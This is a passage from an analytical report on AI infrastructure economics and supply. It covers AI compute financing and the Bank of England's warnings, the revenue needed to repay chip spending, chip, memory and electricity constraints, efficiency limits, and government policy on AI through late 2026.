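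AI developers have less to offer a lender, since they own few assets and have short track records. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains how Anthropic raised money despite this. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Investors have since lent nearly $50 billion for it. The largest part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips (TPUs). A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the loans with interest. If it stops paying, the lenders can have the chips sold.

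Broadcom, which earns money from every TPU system, has promised to cover up to $29 billion of losses on $30 billion of the debt. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%. The guaranteed lenders are also first in line for repayment, so the 2.75-percentage-point gap somewhat overstates what Broadcom's promise is worth.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The deal supports that conclusion for sums of this size, particularly because some lenders took the risk without a guarantee. But Broadcom and its partners want to repeat the arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the first deal's price, that would take about $700 billion of debt, and guarantees on the same terms would expose Broadcom to losses of nearly $600 billion. Investors would have good reason to doubt that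 one supplier could cover such losses.

### The Bank of England's warning

The hyperscalers also buy stakes in AI developers, which use the money to rent compute from the same cloud companies. The cloud companies can then report the rent as revenue and any rise in the developers' value as profit. Amazon's net income of $62.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 included $53.4 billion of pre-tax non-operating gains, mostly from its stake in Anthropic.

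On 26 November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said trouble in one place had become more likely to spread. The Bank put the hyperscalers' ties to the rest of the financial system at about $4 trillion, including leases, guarantees and purchase commitments as well as debt, according to Newmoney's *AI: Το αδιαφανές πλέγμα των $4 τρισ.*, a Greek news report. Circular deals make it hard to tell how much demand is real and who would bear the losses.

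Third-quarter results had already cut the four companies' combined market value by almost $900 billion, with Alphabet down 13% and Amazon 7%. Major share indices fell 4–6% in the three months to late November as investors worried about AI companies' prospects, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The Bank of England thought shares still looked expensive on some measures.

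Falls of that size are much smaller than a crash, and the Bank found that they had spread little to other markets. None of the four companies cut its plans for 2027 in response. Higher interest rates may hurt more than these falls. Government bond yields have reached their highest levels in nearly two decades in several rich countries, which makes further borrowing more expensive. The Bank suspects that AI investment is helping to push rates up by adding to the demand for capital.

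### How much revenue would repay the chips

Whether investors keep paying depends in the end on what customers pay for AI. The revenue needed to repay a given amount of capex follows from the standard formula for a loan:

yearly payment = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

K is the amount spent, r is the yearly return that investors want and n is the number of years the equipment lasts.

Suppose companies spend $1 trillion and investors want a 10% annual return. Alphabet says that about 65% of its technical spending goes on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years, and the rest on data centres that last seven to 40 years. If the $1 trillion is split the same way and the data centres last 20 years, companies would have to pay investors $149 billion a year for the equipment and $41 billion a year for the data centres, a total of $190 billion a year.

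Only part of what customers pay can go towards repaying the investment. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion of its $11.6 billion revenue, or 48%, on compute. If data-centre owners spend a sixth of what they receive on electricity, staff and repairs, 40% of the customers' money is left for repayment. Customers would then have to spend $190 billion / 0.4, or $476 billion a year, for every $1 trillion of capex.

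| Assumption changed | Yearly revenue needed per $1 trillion of capex |
|---|---|
| None | $476 billion |
| Chips last four years | $615 billion |
| Investors accept a 5% return | $390 billion |
| Investors want a 15% return | $569 billion |
| 60% of revenue is left to repay the investment | $317 billion |
| 25% of revenue is left to repay the investment | $761 billion |

Whether a chip keeps its value for six years depends largely on whether compute stays scarce. Much better chips appear every year, but the rent for an H100, launched in 2022, still rose about 30% in four months in early 2026. A glut would make old chips lose their value quickly.

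By this test, the $1.019 trillion of AI capex in 2026 needs about $485 billion of revenue a year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, an annual rate of $67 billion. OpenAI's annual rate passed $25 billion in February, and Todd puts its growth at three- to fourfold a year. At that pace, it would have reached $43–50 billion in August. Together, the two companies' revenue is just under a quarter of what is needed.

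Other companies earn money from the same chips, so the gap is smaller than this suggests. Google sells its own AI services, and Meta uses AI to sell advertising. Goldman's estimates are also lower. According to UDN's *高盛預測 雲端大咖將放緩AI支出*, Goldman thinks the hyperscalers would break even with around $300 billion of AI revenue a year for five years, but strong returns would require users to spend about $1 trillion a year on AI applications.

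The growth of revenue matters more than its present level. Goldman forecasts that the five hyperscalers will spend $3.4 trillion from 2026 to 2028. By the same test, that spending needs about $1.6 trillion of revenue a year. OpenAI and Anthropic could reach that on their own by the second half of 2029 if their combined revenue grew 2.4-fold a year. Both have grown much faster than that. Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, and in the first half of 2026 it was 14 times that of the first half of 2025.

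But Anthropic's quarterly growth has already slowed, from about 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. Even at 45% a quarter, revenue would more than quadruple in a year. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to stronger competition from OpenAI and expects growth to pick up again. If the growth rate instead kept falling by two-thirds every quarter, revenue would level off at a little over $80 billion a year, far short of the target.

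Falling prices make the target harder to reach. If the price of a given piece of AI work falls fourfold a year, customers have to buy almost ten times as much of it for revenue to grow 2.4-fold. Developers avoid this only by regularly selling better models at the old price, so the revenue forecast depends on continued progress, which depends on the revenue. Many customers are also still experimenting. In the first quarter, about 54% of companies discussed AI and productivity in their earnings presentations, but only 2% quantified the effect on profits, according to Goldman's research in UDN.

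The target of $1.6 trillion is about 8% of the $20 trillion that Erdil estimates employers pay for work people could do from home. AI could earn that much without coming close to fully replacing remote workers. If spending doubled several more times, AI would have to take over a large part of that work to cover the spending.

### Railways and telecoms

Computing infrastructure was 1.4% of American output in early 2026, twice its share before the boom, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. CNA's *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* reports that Goldman expects spending on AI hardware and intellectual property to reach $1.4 trillion a year by the end of 2027, or nearly 4% of the American economy. Goldman puts past investment in railways and cars at 2–3% of output. American telecoms investment peaked at a little over 1% in 2000.

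AI spending already exceeds that of the telecoms boom and could pass Goldman's figure for the railways within about a year. British railway building went higher still, taking roughly 7% of national output at its peak in 1847. So an economy can put more into one technology than it now puts into AI, but Britain could not do it for long. Its railway investment had fallen by around three-quarters by the early 1850s, and the next building boom came only in the 1860s.

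The telecoms bust was almost as steep. American telecoms companies roughly halved their investment between 2000 and 2003. Spending on information technology recovered in about five years, but the Nasdaq share index took 15 years to regain its peak. John Turner, a financial historian at Queen's University Belfast, calls such episodes "useful bubbles", because society kept the railways and cables even when investors lost money.

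### What a crash would do

A crash could start with the developers' contracts. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to compute deals worth $630 billion, 70% of which is "non-cancellable". That fixed part, $441 billion, is more than six years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Other counts of its total commitments go as high as $800 billion. Anthropic had $132 billion of cash and short-term investments in June, so it could survive a bad year or two. If revenue stalled for longer, it could not pay, and the cloud companies would lose a major customer just as their stakes in it lost value, which is the kind of chain the Bank of England has in mind.

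After a crash, the chips would keep running under new owners. Bankrupt telecoms companies' cables were resold cheaply after 2001, and surviving AI labs could likewise rent compute cheaply. But cables and railway lines last for decades, while most AI spending goes on equipment with a working life of about six years. Five years after a crash, only the buildings and their electricity connections would still be of much use. These are slow to build, so already having them could let the next boom start faster than this one did.

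Better chips would make up for part of the lost money. If compute per dollar improved 1.5-fold a year and companies halved their spending, they could buy as much new compute as before within two years. After a three-quarters cut, getting back to that level would take about three and a half years.

The growth rates of the inputs give an estimate of how long a fall in spending would delay AI progress. If spending halved in 2029 and stayed at that level for five years before growth resumed, the five years without growth would delay progress by 1.9 years, because spending accounts for 38% of the growth in effective compute. The initial loss of half the compute would add another three and a half months. The total delay would be just over two years if researchers kept improving their methods at the present rate, and nearly four if that improvement slowed in proportion to compute. Slower improvement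 in chips would lengthen the delay.

A slump like the one after 2000 would therefore take up only a small part of the nineteen years to 2045. The bigger risk is that investors come back but never again let spending grow much faster than the economy. Progress would then follow one of the slower paths from 2030.

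## Whether chips and electricity can be supplied fast enough

Even with patient investors, AI companies need enough chips and the electricity to run them. In 2024 and 2025, electricity was their main limit. In 2026, chips became the tighter limit for many of them, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026). The two shortages are linked because a company that expects to wait for power orders fewer chips, and chip makers with fewer orders build fewer factories.

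### From silicon wafer to finished chip

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and other companies design AI chips. TSMC prints the designs onto silicon discs, called wafers, with machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to draw features smaller than a virus. It then cuts the wafers into logic dies, the parts that do the arithmetic. Other companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the logic dies very quickly. Finally, TSMC packages the dies and memory together.

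| Step | Main suppliers | Supply in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | Every new advanced factory needs them |
| Logic wafers | TSMC, with about 90% of the most advanced chips | Newest production lines full |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Very short |
| Packaging | TSMC | Tight but easing |

AI chip output can grow only as fast as the slowest production step, which has changed over time. In 2023 that step was packaging. TSMC has since expanded its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month to about 70,000. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest chip designers used over 90% of the world's packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. AI companies could still get more logic dies by outbidding phone makers for TSMC's production slots.

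TSMC has little spare capacity left for the newest AI chips. The 3-nanometre lines that make them ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025. Since late 2025 they have run at close to 100% and sometimes above it, partly because TSMC has postponed maintenance. Customers have booked the next generation of production through 2028, and they booked all the output of one planned Arizona factory before construction began.

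Growth rates allow a rough estimate of how long AI companies can keep taking wafers from other industries. The total computing power of new AI chips grows about 2.5-fold a year, while each chip gets about 1.6 times as fast, so the number of chips has to grow about 1.6-fold a year. Starting from 12% of advanced wafers in 2025, AI would need as many by late 2029 as the whole world made in 2025. With Todd's more recent figure of about half of TSMC's most advanced capacity, AI would reach that point in 2028, and the slower growth he expects to follow would also start earlier.

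A new chip factory takes two to four years to build, so today's supply depends on decisions that manufacturers made in 2023 and 2024. TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in those years than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had just set off the AI boom. They had expanded during the pandemic, when customers placed duplicate orders to secure enough chips, and were left with excess capacity. Memory makers have particular reason to be careful, because repeated gluts have reduced their industry from over 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three.

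### Why memory may stay scarce longest

Memory will probably be the hardest part of the chip supply chain to expand. A gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes three to four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, and each generation of AI chip carries more HBM. Memory makers used to increase output by fitting more data onto each wafer, but CNAS notes that progress on this has stalled over the past decade. They now have to build factories instead. AI already accounts for most of the demand for DRAM, the kind of memory that HBM, phones and laptops all use, so AI companies can't gain much more by outbidding other buyers.

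Forecasts also suggest that memory chips will stay scarce for longer than logic chips. The chief executive of TSMC, which makes logic chips, said in April that supply of its chips would meet demand in 2027. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027. SK Hynix's chief executive said it could continue until 2030. His company benefits when worried customers sign long contracts, but its competitor Micron also expects supply to fall well short of demand for the foreseeable future.

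It is less clear whether chips or data centres are the tighter limit in late 2026. CNAS thought in May that chips were already the tighter one. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) wrote in *Datacenters 2027* in October that memory and logic chips might become the main constraint in 2027 or 2028, which implies that buildings and power were still the main constraint at the time. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells data on chips and data centres. The limit also varies between companies. Microsoft's main worry in late 2025 was energy, while OpenAI executives said in early 2026 that their limit had moved from power to chips.

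### How fast computing capacity is growing

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after ChatGPT's success. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Growth may have slowed further during that period, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also be a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia's sales figures up to July did not yet include its new Rubin chips.

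The supply of computing power can still jump when a new chip design arrives. Broadcom, which works with Google on its AI chips, shipped computing power equal to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. It shipped about 65% more chips, and they were more powerful on average.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that chip companies had sold the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s by late 2025. That stock would reach about 1.5 billion by the end of 2030 if it grew 2.5-fold a year, or 114 million if growth immediately fell to 1.5-fold a year. The training run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030 would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents, or about 18% of the smaller total. If the run had to finish in ten weeks, it would need about half of that total. Chip production could therefore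 slow a great deal and still supply such a run, although one company would have to control an unusually large share of the world's chips.

### The compute crunch

AI companies also need chips to serve customers. In May, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compared the number of tokens that the world's newest chips could produce with the number that customers wanted.

A model first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then generates its answer one token at a time. The chips have to read the model's parameters from memory again for each token, so memory speed matters more than arithmetic speed at this stage. Epoch's example was Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model whose trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips needs about 0.9 milliseconds to read them all.

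The rack would waste most of its computing power if it did this for one user at a time, so it serves many users together, and each reading of the parameters produces one token for every user. Epoch calculated that with prompts of 8,000 tokens, a rack could serve about 870 users before arithmetic became the limit. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, it could serve only about 130, because longer prompts need far more arithmetic and each user's conversation also takes up memory.

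Epoch adjusted its calculation to match 111 real tests, then estimated what all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce if they did nothing else. These chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power.

| Length of prompt | Supply, in output tokens per second | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | General questions |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | Coding agents |
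| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | Agents on long tasks |

Epoch estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second. Demand was growing about tenfold a year and supply about 3.4-fold. At those rates, demand for medium-length prompts would overtake supply within five months on the high estimate and in about three years on the low one. For the longest prompts, the high estimate already exceeded supply.

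These estimates are very rough, because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind today's demand are, and Epoch left out improvements that let smaller models do the same work. Chip designers are also responding to the shift toward agents. Epoch reported in November that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

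A shortage of chips or electricity would raise prices for the largest models and push ordinary users toward smaller ones. Its effect on progress toward AGI is harder to predict, because a lab that sells more tokens has fewer chips left for experiments but earns more money to buy more. Labs have already had to choose between serving customers and running experiments. Anthropic, for example, has tightened customers' usage limits at busy times.

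### How much electricity AI uses

The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, roughly the peak demand of New York State, if they all ran at full power. Epoch AI calculated this by adding up the chips' rated power and multiplying by 2.5 to cover cooling, networking and other equipment.

Actual use is lower because chips don't always run at full power. According to Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?*, AI used around 0.5% of the world's electricity in 2025. That is about 140 terawatt-hours, or an average of 16 gigawatts. If capacity roughly doubled to 30 gigawatts over the year, it averaged about 22 gigawatts, so AI used about three-quarters of what its chips could have drawn.

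The largest AI data center by power capacity is now the New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Its computing equipment can draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 follows with 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, with 824. Epoch expects such estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Cooling adds 20% to 40% to a site's power needs.

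The power capacity of the largest AI site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. At that pace it would reach about 3,600 megawatts in spring 2028. The largest site now under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should have 2,263 megawatts by then. Unless a company starts and finishes a much larger site within 18 months, this growth is about to slow.

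Slower growth in site size would matter most for very large training runs. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a report by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI, forecasts that the largest run of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. The biggest power plant in the United States can generate about 7 gigawatts. Epoch has worked out how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but it thinks companies would build larger single sites first.

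But leading labs may not need runs of that size. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If Llama 3.1's 27 megawatts is a guide, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 68 megawatts for ten weeks, less than a tenth of the power New Carlisle already has. Labs can spread their other work, such as experiments and serving customers, over many sites.

### Ways to supply the power

The largest AI campuses go from empty land to operation in under two years. Most ways of supplying their electricity take longer.

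| Source of power | Time needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| New grid connection | Two to five years for some equipment | Shortage of transformers and switchgear |
| Small gas turbines on site | A few months | Air pollution and the need for spare units |
| New large gas turbines | Two to five years | Manufacturers' order backlogs |
| Batteries | About 100 days for an early 100-megawatt project in South Australia | They run down after a few hours |
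| Restarted nuclear reactor | About four years, as planned at Three Mile Island | Few closed reactors are fit to restart |
| New nuclear reactor | Ten years of construction for each of the two newest at Vogtle, Georgia | Cost and delay |

The equipment times come from *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here*, though some orders arrive sooner. Waiting for a grid connection can take as long as waiting for the equipment. American power plants that opened in 2023 had typically applied to join the grid about five years earlier, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Grid operators have to study whether each new plant or large customer would overload existing lines, and they may have to redo the studies for other applicants when one withdraws.

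Some developers avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating power on site. Gas turbines let xAI open its first Colossus data centre, a 140-megawatt site, so quickly. But a site without a grid connection needs spare generators to cover repairs and sudden changes in load. The IEA estimates that developers have to install 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre uses. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, which lengthened the wait for new ones. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts of data-centre demand by 2030, less than AI's chips could already draw at the end of 2025. The grid therefore still has to supply most of the growth.

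The existing grid could carry much more load if data centres used less power at peak times. Utilities build enough capacity for the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings, and much of it sits idle the rest of the year. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) cites an estimate that the American grid could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users cut their yearly consumption by 0.25% at peak times, equivalent to switching off completely for 22 hours a year. Batteries or on-site generators could cover some of those hours, and the IEA thinks data centres could have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030. Developers need batteries anyway, because an AI data centre's load can swing by more than half the centre's rated capacity within a second.

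Developers can also afford expensive electricity. At $80 per megawatt-hour, a gigawatt running all year costs about $700 million. Anthropic's $34.5 billion chip deal, which covers slightly more than a gigawatt, costs about $7 billion a year when spread over five years. Doubling the electricity price would therefore raise the combined cost by only about 9%. High prices alone won't stop the build-out, though they may turn local residents against it. New reactors will contribute little before the mid-2030s, but they could still matter for AGI in the roughly ten years between then and 2045.

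### Fifty gigawatts or twenty-five

Power use grows more slowly than computing capacity because chips become more efficient:

growth in power = growth in compute / growth in efficiency

Epoch AI found that leading chips have become 40% more energy-efficient each year, and a broader group 26%. If efficiency improves by 28% a year and computing capacity grows 2.5-fold, the power needed grows 1.95-fold a year (2.5 / 1.28), close to the twofold yearly growth that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) measured for the largest systems. At that rate, AI's power needs would rise from 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 59 at the end of 2026 and 114 at the end of 2027, an increase of about 56 gigawatts in 2027 alone.

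SemiAnalysis expects almost that much construction. It forecasts that companies around the world will add over 50 gigawatts of data centres in 2027, about as much as the entire industry had built by the end of 2024. Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter thought an earlier forecast of 43 gigawatts was too high. He expected about 25, which he called a hunch.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues replied with satellite pictures of 40 campuses in an advanced stage of construction, with over 24 gigawatts due in 2027. Most were more than half finished and had their outdoor cooling and electrical equipment in place. Gerstner would be right only if many of these campuses slipped into 2028 or the hundreds of smaller sites added almost nothing.

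Satellite images suggest that 25 gigawatts is too low, but they don't prove that 50 gigawatts will be usable. They can't show whether a utility will deliver power on time or whether a data centre's owner has enough chips. SemiAnalysis sells the database behind the forecast, and the forecast's total includes data centres that aren't for AI.

AI's growth depends heavily on which forecast is right. If all the new capacity went to AI, an extra 50 gigawatts would raise its electricity supply by 85% in 2027, and with more efficient chips, computing capacity could grow about 2.4-fold. An extra 25 gigawatts would allow only 1.8-fold growth, close to the rates that Todd and others expect after 2030.

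### When AI would use a tenth of the world's electricity

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, according to Brookings. That implies a world total of about 27,700 terawatt-hours. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of the world's total, which implies that the total will grow 2.3% a year to about 31,700. At that rate, the world's consumption averages about 3,300 gigawatts in 2026.

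| End of year | AI capacity if it grows 1.95-fold a year | Share of world electricity at full power |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 59 gigawatts | 1.8% |
| 2027 | 114 gigawatts | 3.4% |
| 2028 | 223 gigawatts | 6.5% |
| 2029 | 436 gigawatts | 12.3% |
| 2030 | 852 gigawatts | 24% |

AI would be using more than a tenth of the world's electricity by about September 2029, or by early 2030 if it used only three-quarters of its capacity, as it seems to have done in 2025. Starting from half of today's figure would delay the date by only about 13 months.

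On the same trend, AI would use a tenth of American electricity during 2027, much sooner than it would reach that share worldwide. About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, which uses an average of about 500 gigawatts of electricity.

The IEA's own forecast is far lower. It expects AI data centres' electricity consumption to triple between 2025 and 2030. They would then use about as much as other data centres, according to Our World in Data, or around 1.5% of the world's electricity. Consumption would grow by about 25% a year, which would let computing capacity grow only 1.6-fold a year. The forecast already looks hard to reconcile with the construction under way. If companies add 50 gigawatts in 2027 and use three-quarters of it, that year's additions alone will consume about 330 terawatt-hours a year, or 70% of the increase the IEA expects over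 five years. The IEA says there could be more growth after 2030, once manufacturers have expanded.

The simple extrapolation is also unlikely to hold until 2030. If the world's average electricity supply grows by 2.3% a year, it will increase by about 77 gigawatts in 2028. For the extrapolation to hold, AI capacity would have to grow by 109 gigawatts that year. Even if the added capacity ran at three-quarters of its maximum, it would use slightly more than all the new supply, and homes, factories and electric cars would have to use less. AI's growth will therefore probably slow around 2028 unless countries build power plants much faster than they do now.

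If AI never gets more than a tenth of the world's electricity, and supply keeps growing 2.3% a year, AI will have at most about 507 gigawatts in 2045, or 8.6 times its power capacity at the end of 2026. If chips also become 28% more efficient every year for those nineteen years, each watt will do 109 times as much computing. Total computing capacity could then grow about 940-fold, an average of 43% a year. Better chips would matter much more than new power plants over this period, because without chip improvements computing capacity could grow only 8.6-fold.

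### How much more efficient chips can become

Each of the GB200 chips in Epoch's analysis can perform about 10¹⁶ low-precision operations a second. At roughly 1,000 watts per chip, an operation takes about 10⁻¹³ joules. Landauer's limit, the physical minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Today's chips use some 30 million times that amount per operation.

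Ordinary chips can't come near to closing that gap. One multiplication switches hundreds or thousands of transistors, and each switch needs far more than the minimum energy so that random heat doesn't flip it. The energy needed to switch a transistor rises with the square of the voltage, and until about 2005, engineers could lower the voltage each time they shrank transistors. They have saved much less energy this way since then, because transistors that run at very low voltages leak current even when off.

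Chip designers have compensated partly by using numbers with fewer bits. Each halving roughly doubles a chip's speed, so moving from 32 bits to 4 made chips about eight times faster. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes this source of improvement as almost used up, since a number can't get much shorter than 4 bits.

In 2024, Epoch AI thought a 50-fold improvement was possible. If that figure applies to energy efficiency, gains of 28% a year could continue until about 2040. About a 30-fold improvement would remain today, so an AI industry limited to a tenth of the world's electricity could expand its computing capacity about 260-fold by 2045, instead of the 940-fold possible if the gains continued until then. The limit may be higher, because 50-fold was a minimum.

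Moving data often uses more energy than calculating with it. Reading one bit from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes about 4 picojoules (a picojoule is 10⁻¹² joules), so fetching a 4-bit parameter takes around 16 picojoules, over a hundred times as much as the operation that uses it. Serving hundreds of users together divides that energy among them. But an agent with a very long history also needs its own data for every token, and the energy to read that data can't be shared with other users.

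New hardware could reduce the energy used to move data. Engineers can place memory directly on top of the processor, which shortens the wires but makes the chip harder to cool. They can also replace copper links between chips with optical ones, since light travels long distances with little loss. Some experimental chips calculate inside the memory, so the parameters don't have to move, but many use analogue signals that introduce errors. Building one model's parameters permanently into a chip would save a lot of energy, but the chip would be useless once the model was out of date.

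A reversible computer, which never erases information, could in principle use less energy than Landauer's limit, because the limit applies only to erasure. Nobody has built a practical one, and it would have to run slowly to save energy.

A radical change in chip technology would need to start soon to matter by 2045. Researchers made the first images with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography in the mid-1980s, but chip makers began mass production with it only in 2019. If a completely new kind of chip supplies much of the world's computing in 2045, it is therefore probably already in a laboratory. AI could shorten the design work, but companies would still have to build and test the factories.

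Compute per dollar has also been improving more slowly than the 1.5-fold a year that Genewein and colleagues use. Epoch AI finds that AI chips' performance per dollar has doubled every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or improved 1.32-fold a year. At that rate, if spending grew only 3% a year after 2030, physical compute would increase about 100-fold between 2030 and 2045 instead of 680-fold. If progress in methods slowed in proportion, effective compute would grow as much in those fifteen years as it would in three and a half years at today's pace, instead of five. Effective compute in 2045 would be about 73 million times today's level, compared with 2.5 billion times if compute per dollar improved 1.5-fold a year.

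## Whether governments help, hinder or deliberately slow AI

Chip factories, power lines and data centres all need government permission, and governments help pay for a few of them. So far, supportive policies have mostly made construction a little cheaper or earlier. The restrictions now under discussion in the United States could have a larger effect, because some would limit AI development directly.

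### Permits, power and public money

Slow permits delay computing capacity but don't permanently remove it. AI computing capacity grows about 2.5-fold a year, so if every new data centre in the world opened a year late, capacity at any date would be about 40% of what it would otherwise have been. With effective compute growing 11.25-fold a year, that loss would set progress back by about four and a half months.

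In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts. The Department of Energy also offered developers land at four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Land is cheap compared with chips, so such sites help mainly if they already have high-capacity power lines.

States and utilities control most of the rules for connecting to the grid. A 2025 Texas law requires large new users to be able to cut their demand in an emergency. If other states did the same, data centres could use more of the grid's idle capacity. That capacity was estimated earlier at 76 gigawatts, and AI's power needs would grow by less than that in 2027 if the recent trend continued.

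Public money is small beside private spending. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for American chip factories, about 4% of what the world is spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 alone. Congress later raised a tax credit for building such factories from 25% to 35%. Since 2025, companies have also been able to deduct the full cost of servers from their taxable profits immediately. For an investor who wants a 10% return, the immediate deduction is worth roughly 3% of the purchase price. The factory subsidies probably matter more, because chip makers had been reluctant to expand.

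Immigration rules and research grants affect methods more than hardware. The think tank MacroPolo found that about as many of the leading AI researchers working in the United States in 2022 had earned their first degree in China as in the United States. In September 2025 the US government imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which many skilled foreign workers use. Many universities can't afford the fee, though leading labs easily can.

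Public grants can be very important for ideas that companies see no profit in. The Canadian institute CIFAR, which is largely government-funded, began funding Geoffrey Hinton's work on neural networks in 2004, when the approach was unfashionable. Hinton and two of his students built the neural network AlexNet in 2012. If AGI needs a new idea, such grants could do more to bring it about than chip subsidies.

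### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them to China since October 2022, but the policy has not been consistent. In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China its H200, a more powerful chip than earlier rules allowed, if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

Enforcement is also imperfect. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes hearings in early December where members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of it.

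A rough calculation suggests how much the controls could matter. In 2025, Epoch AI counted about five times as much AI supercomputing power in the United States as in China. Effective compute grows fivefold in about eight months at its present rate, so a shortage of that size would put China about eight months behind. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* puts the actual gap between the two countries' models at six to 12 months. The two figures match partly by luck, since Chinese labs gain by copying American ones. China would also probably have had fewer chips than the United States even without the controls.

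US export controls on chips probably have little effect on when the first AGI arrives anywhere. While chips are scarce, American companies buy the ones that China can't, so the world's total barely changes. Over time, the controls give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, which could add to the world's supply in the 2030s.

### The United States, China and the European Union

| | United States | China | European Union |
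|---|---|---|---|
| Public money | $39 billion for chip factories, plus tax credits | 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in a state chip fund set up in 2024 | €20 billion planned for AI "gigafactories" |
| Electricity | Long waits for grid connections | Added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, almost nine times as much as the US | Scarce in some hubs, such as Dublin |
| AI chips | Has most of the world's supply | Cannot freely buy the best foreign chips | Can buy them but has few very large sites |
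| Rules for advanced models | State laws and a voluntary federal accord | Security assessment before public release | Safety duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP |

China's main shortage is chips, and it could power many more than it has. The European Union can buy chips but plans to use relatively few. It said in 2025 that it wanted up to five gigafactories with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Even if each chip were three times as powerful as an H100, all five sites together would only match Colossus 2.

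Europe has more influence through its AI Act, which applies to American and Chinese companies that offer models there. Developers of the largest models must assess serious risks and report incidents, and the European Commission can order a dangerous model off the market. But the law doesn't stop a company from training a more capable model elsewhere.

### Local bans and state laws

American towns and counties can block data centres through their planning rules. In August 2025, after residents objected to a proposed site, St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year. Data Center Watch, which tracks such opposition, counted $98 billion of projects that local opponents blocked or delayed in one quarter of 2025.

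Much of the data-centre construction that local bans block moves elsewhere. When Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022, developers built many across the border in Malaysia. Bans could slow AI substantially only if they spread to most places with spare electricity or a national government adopted one.

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for the largest AI developers. California's has been in force since January 2026. New York's takes effect in January 2027 and will require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will be the first state to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). These laws mainly make companies disclose risks and don't limit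 how capable a model can become.

AI laws can become outdated quickly. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer.

### Three bills in Congress

The three main federal proposals would all set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None had become law by early December 2026.

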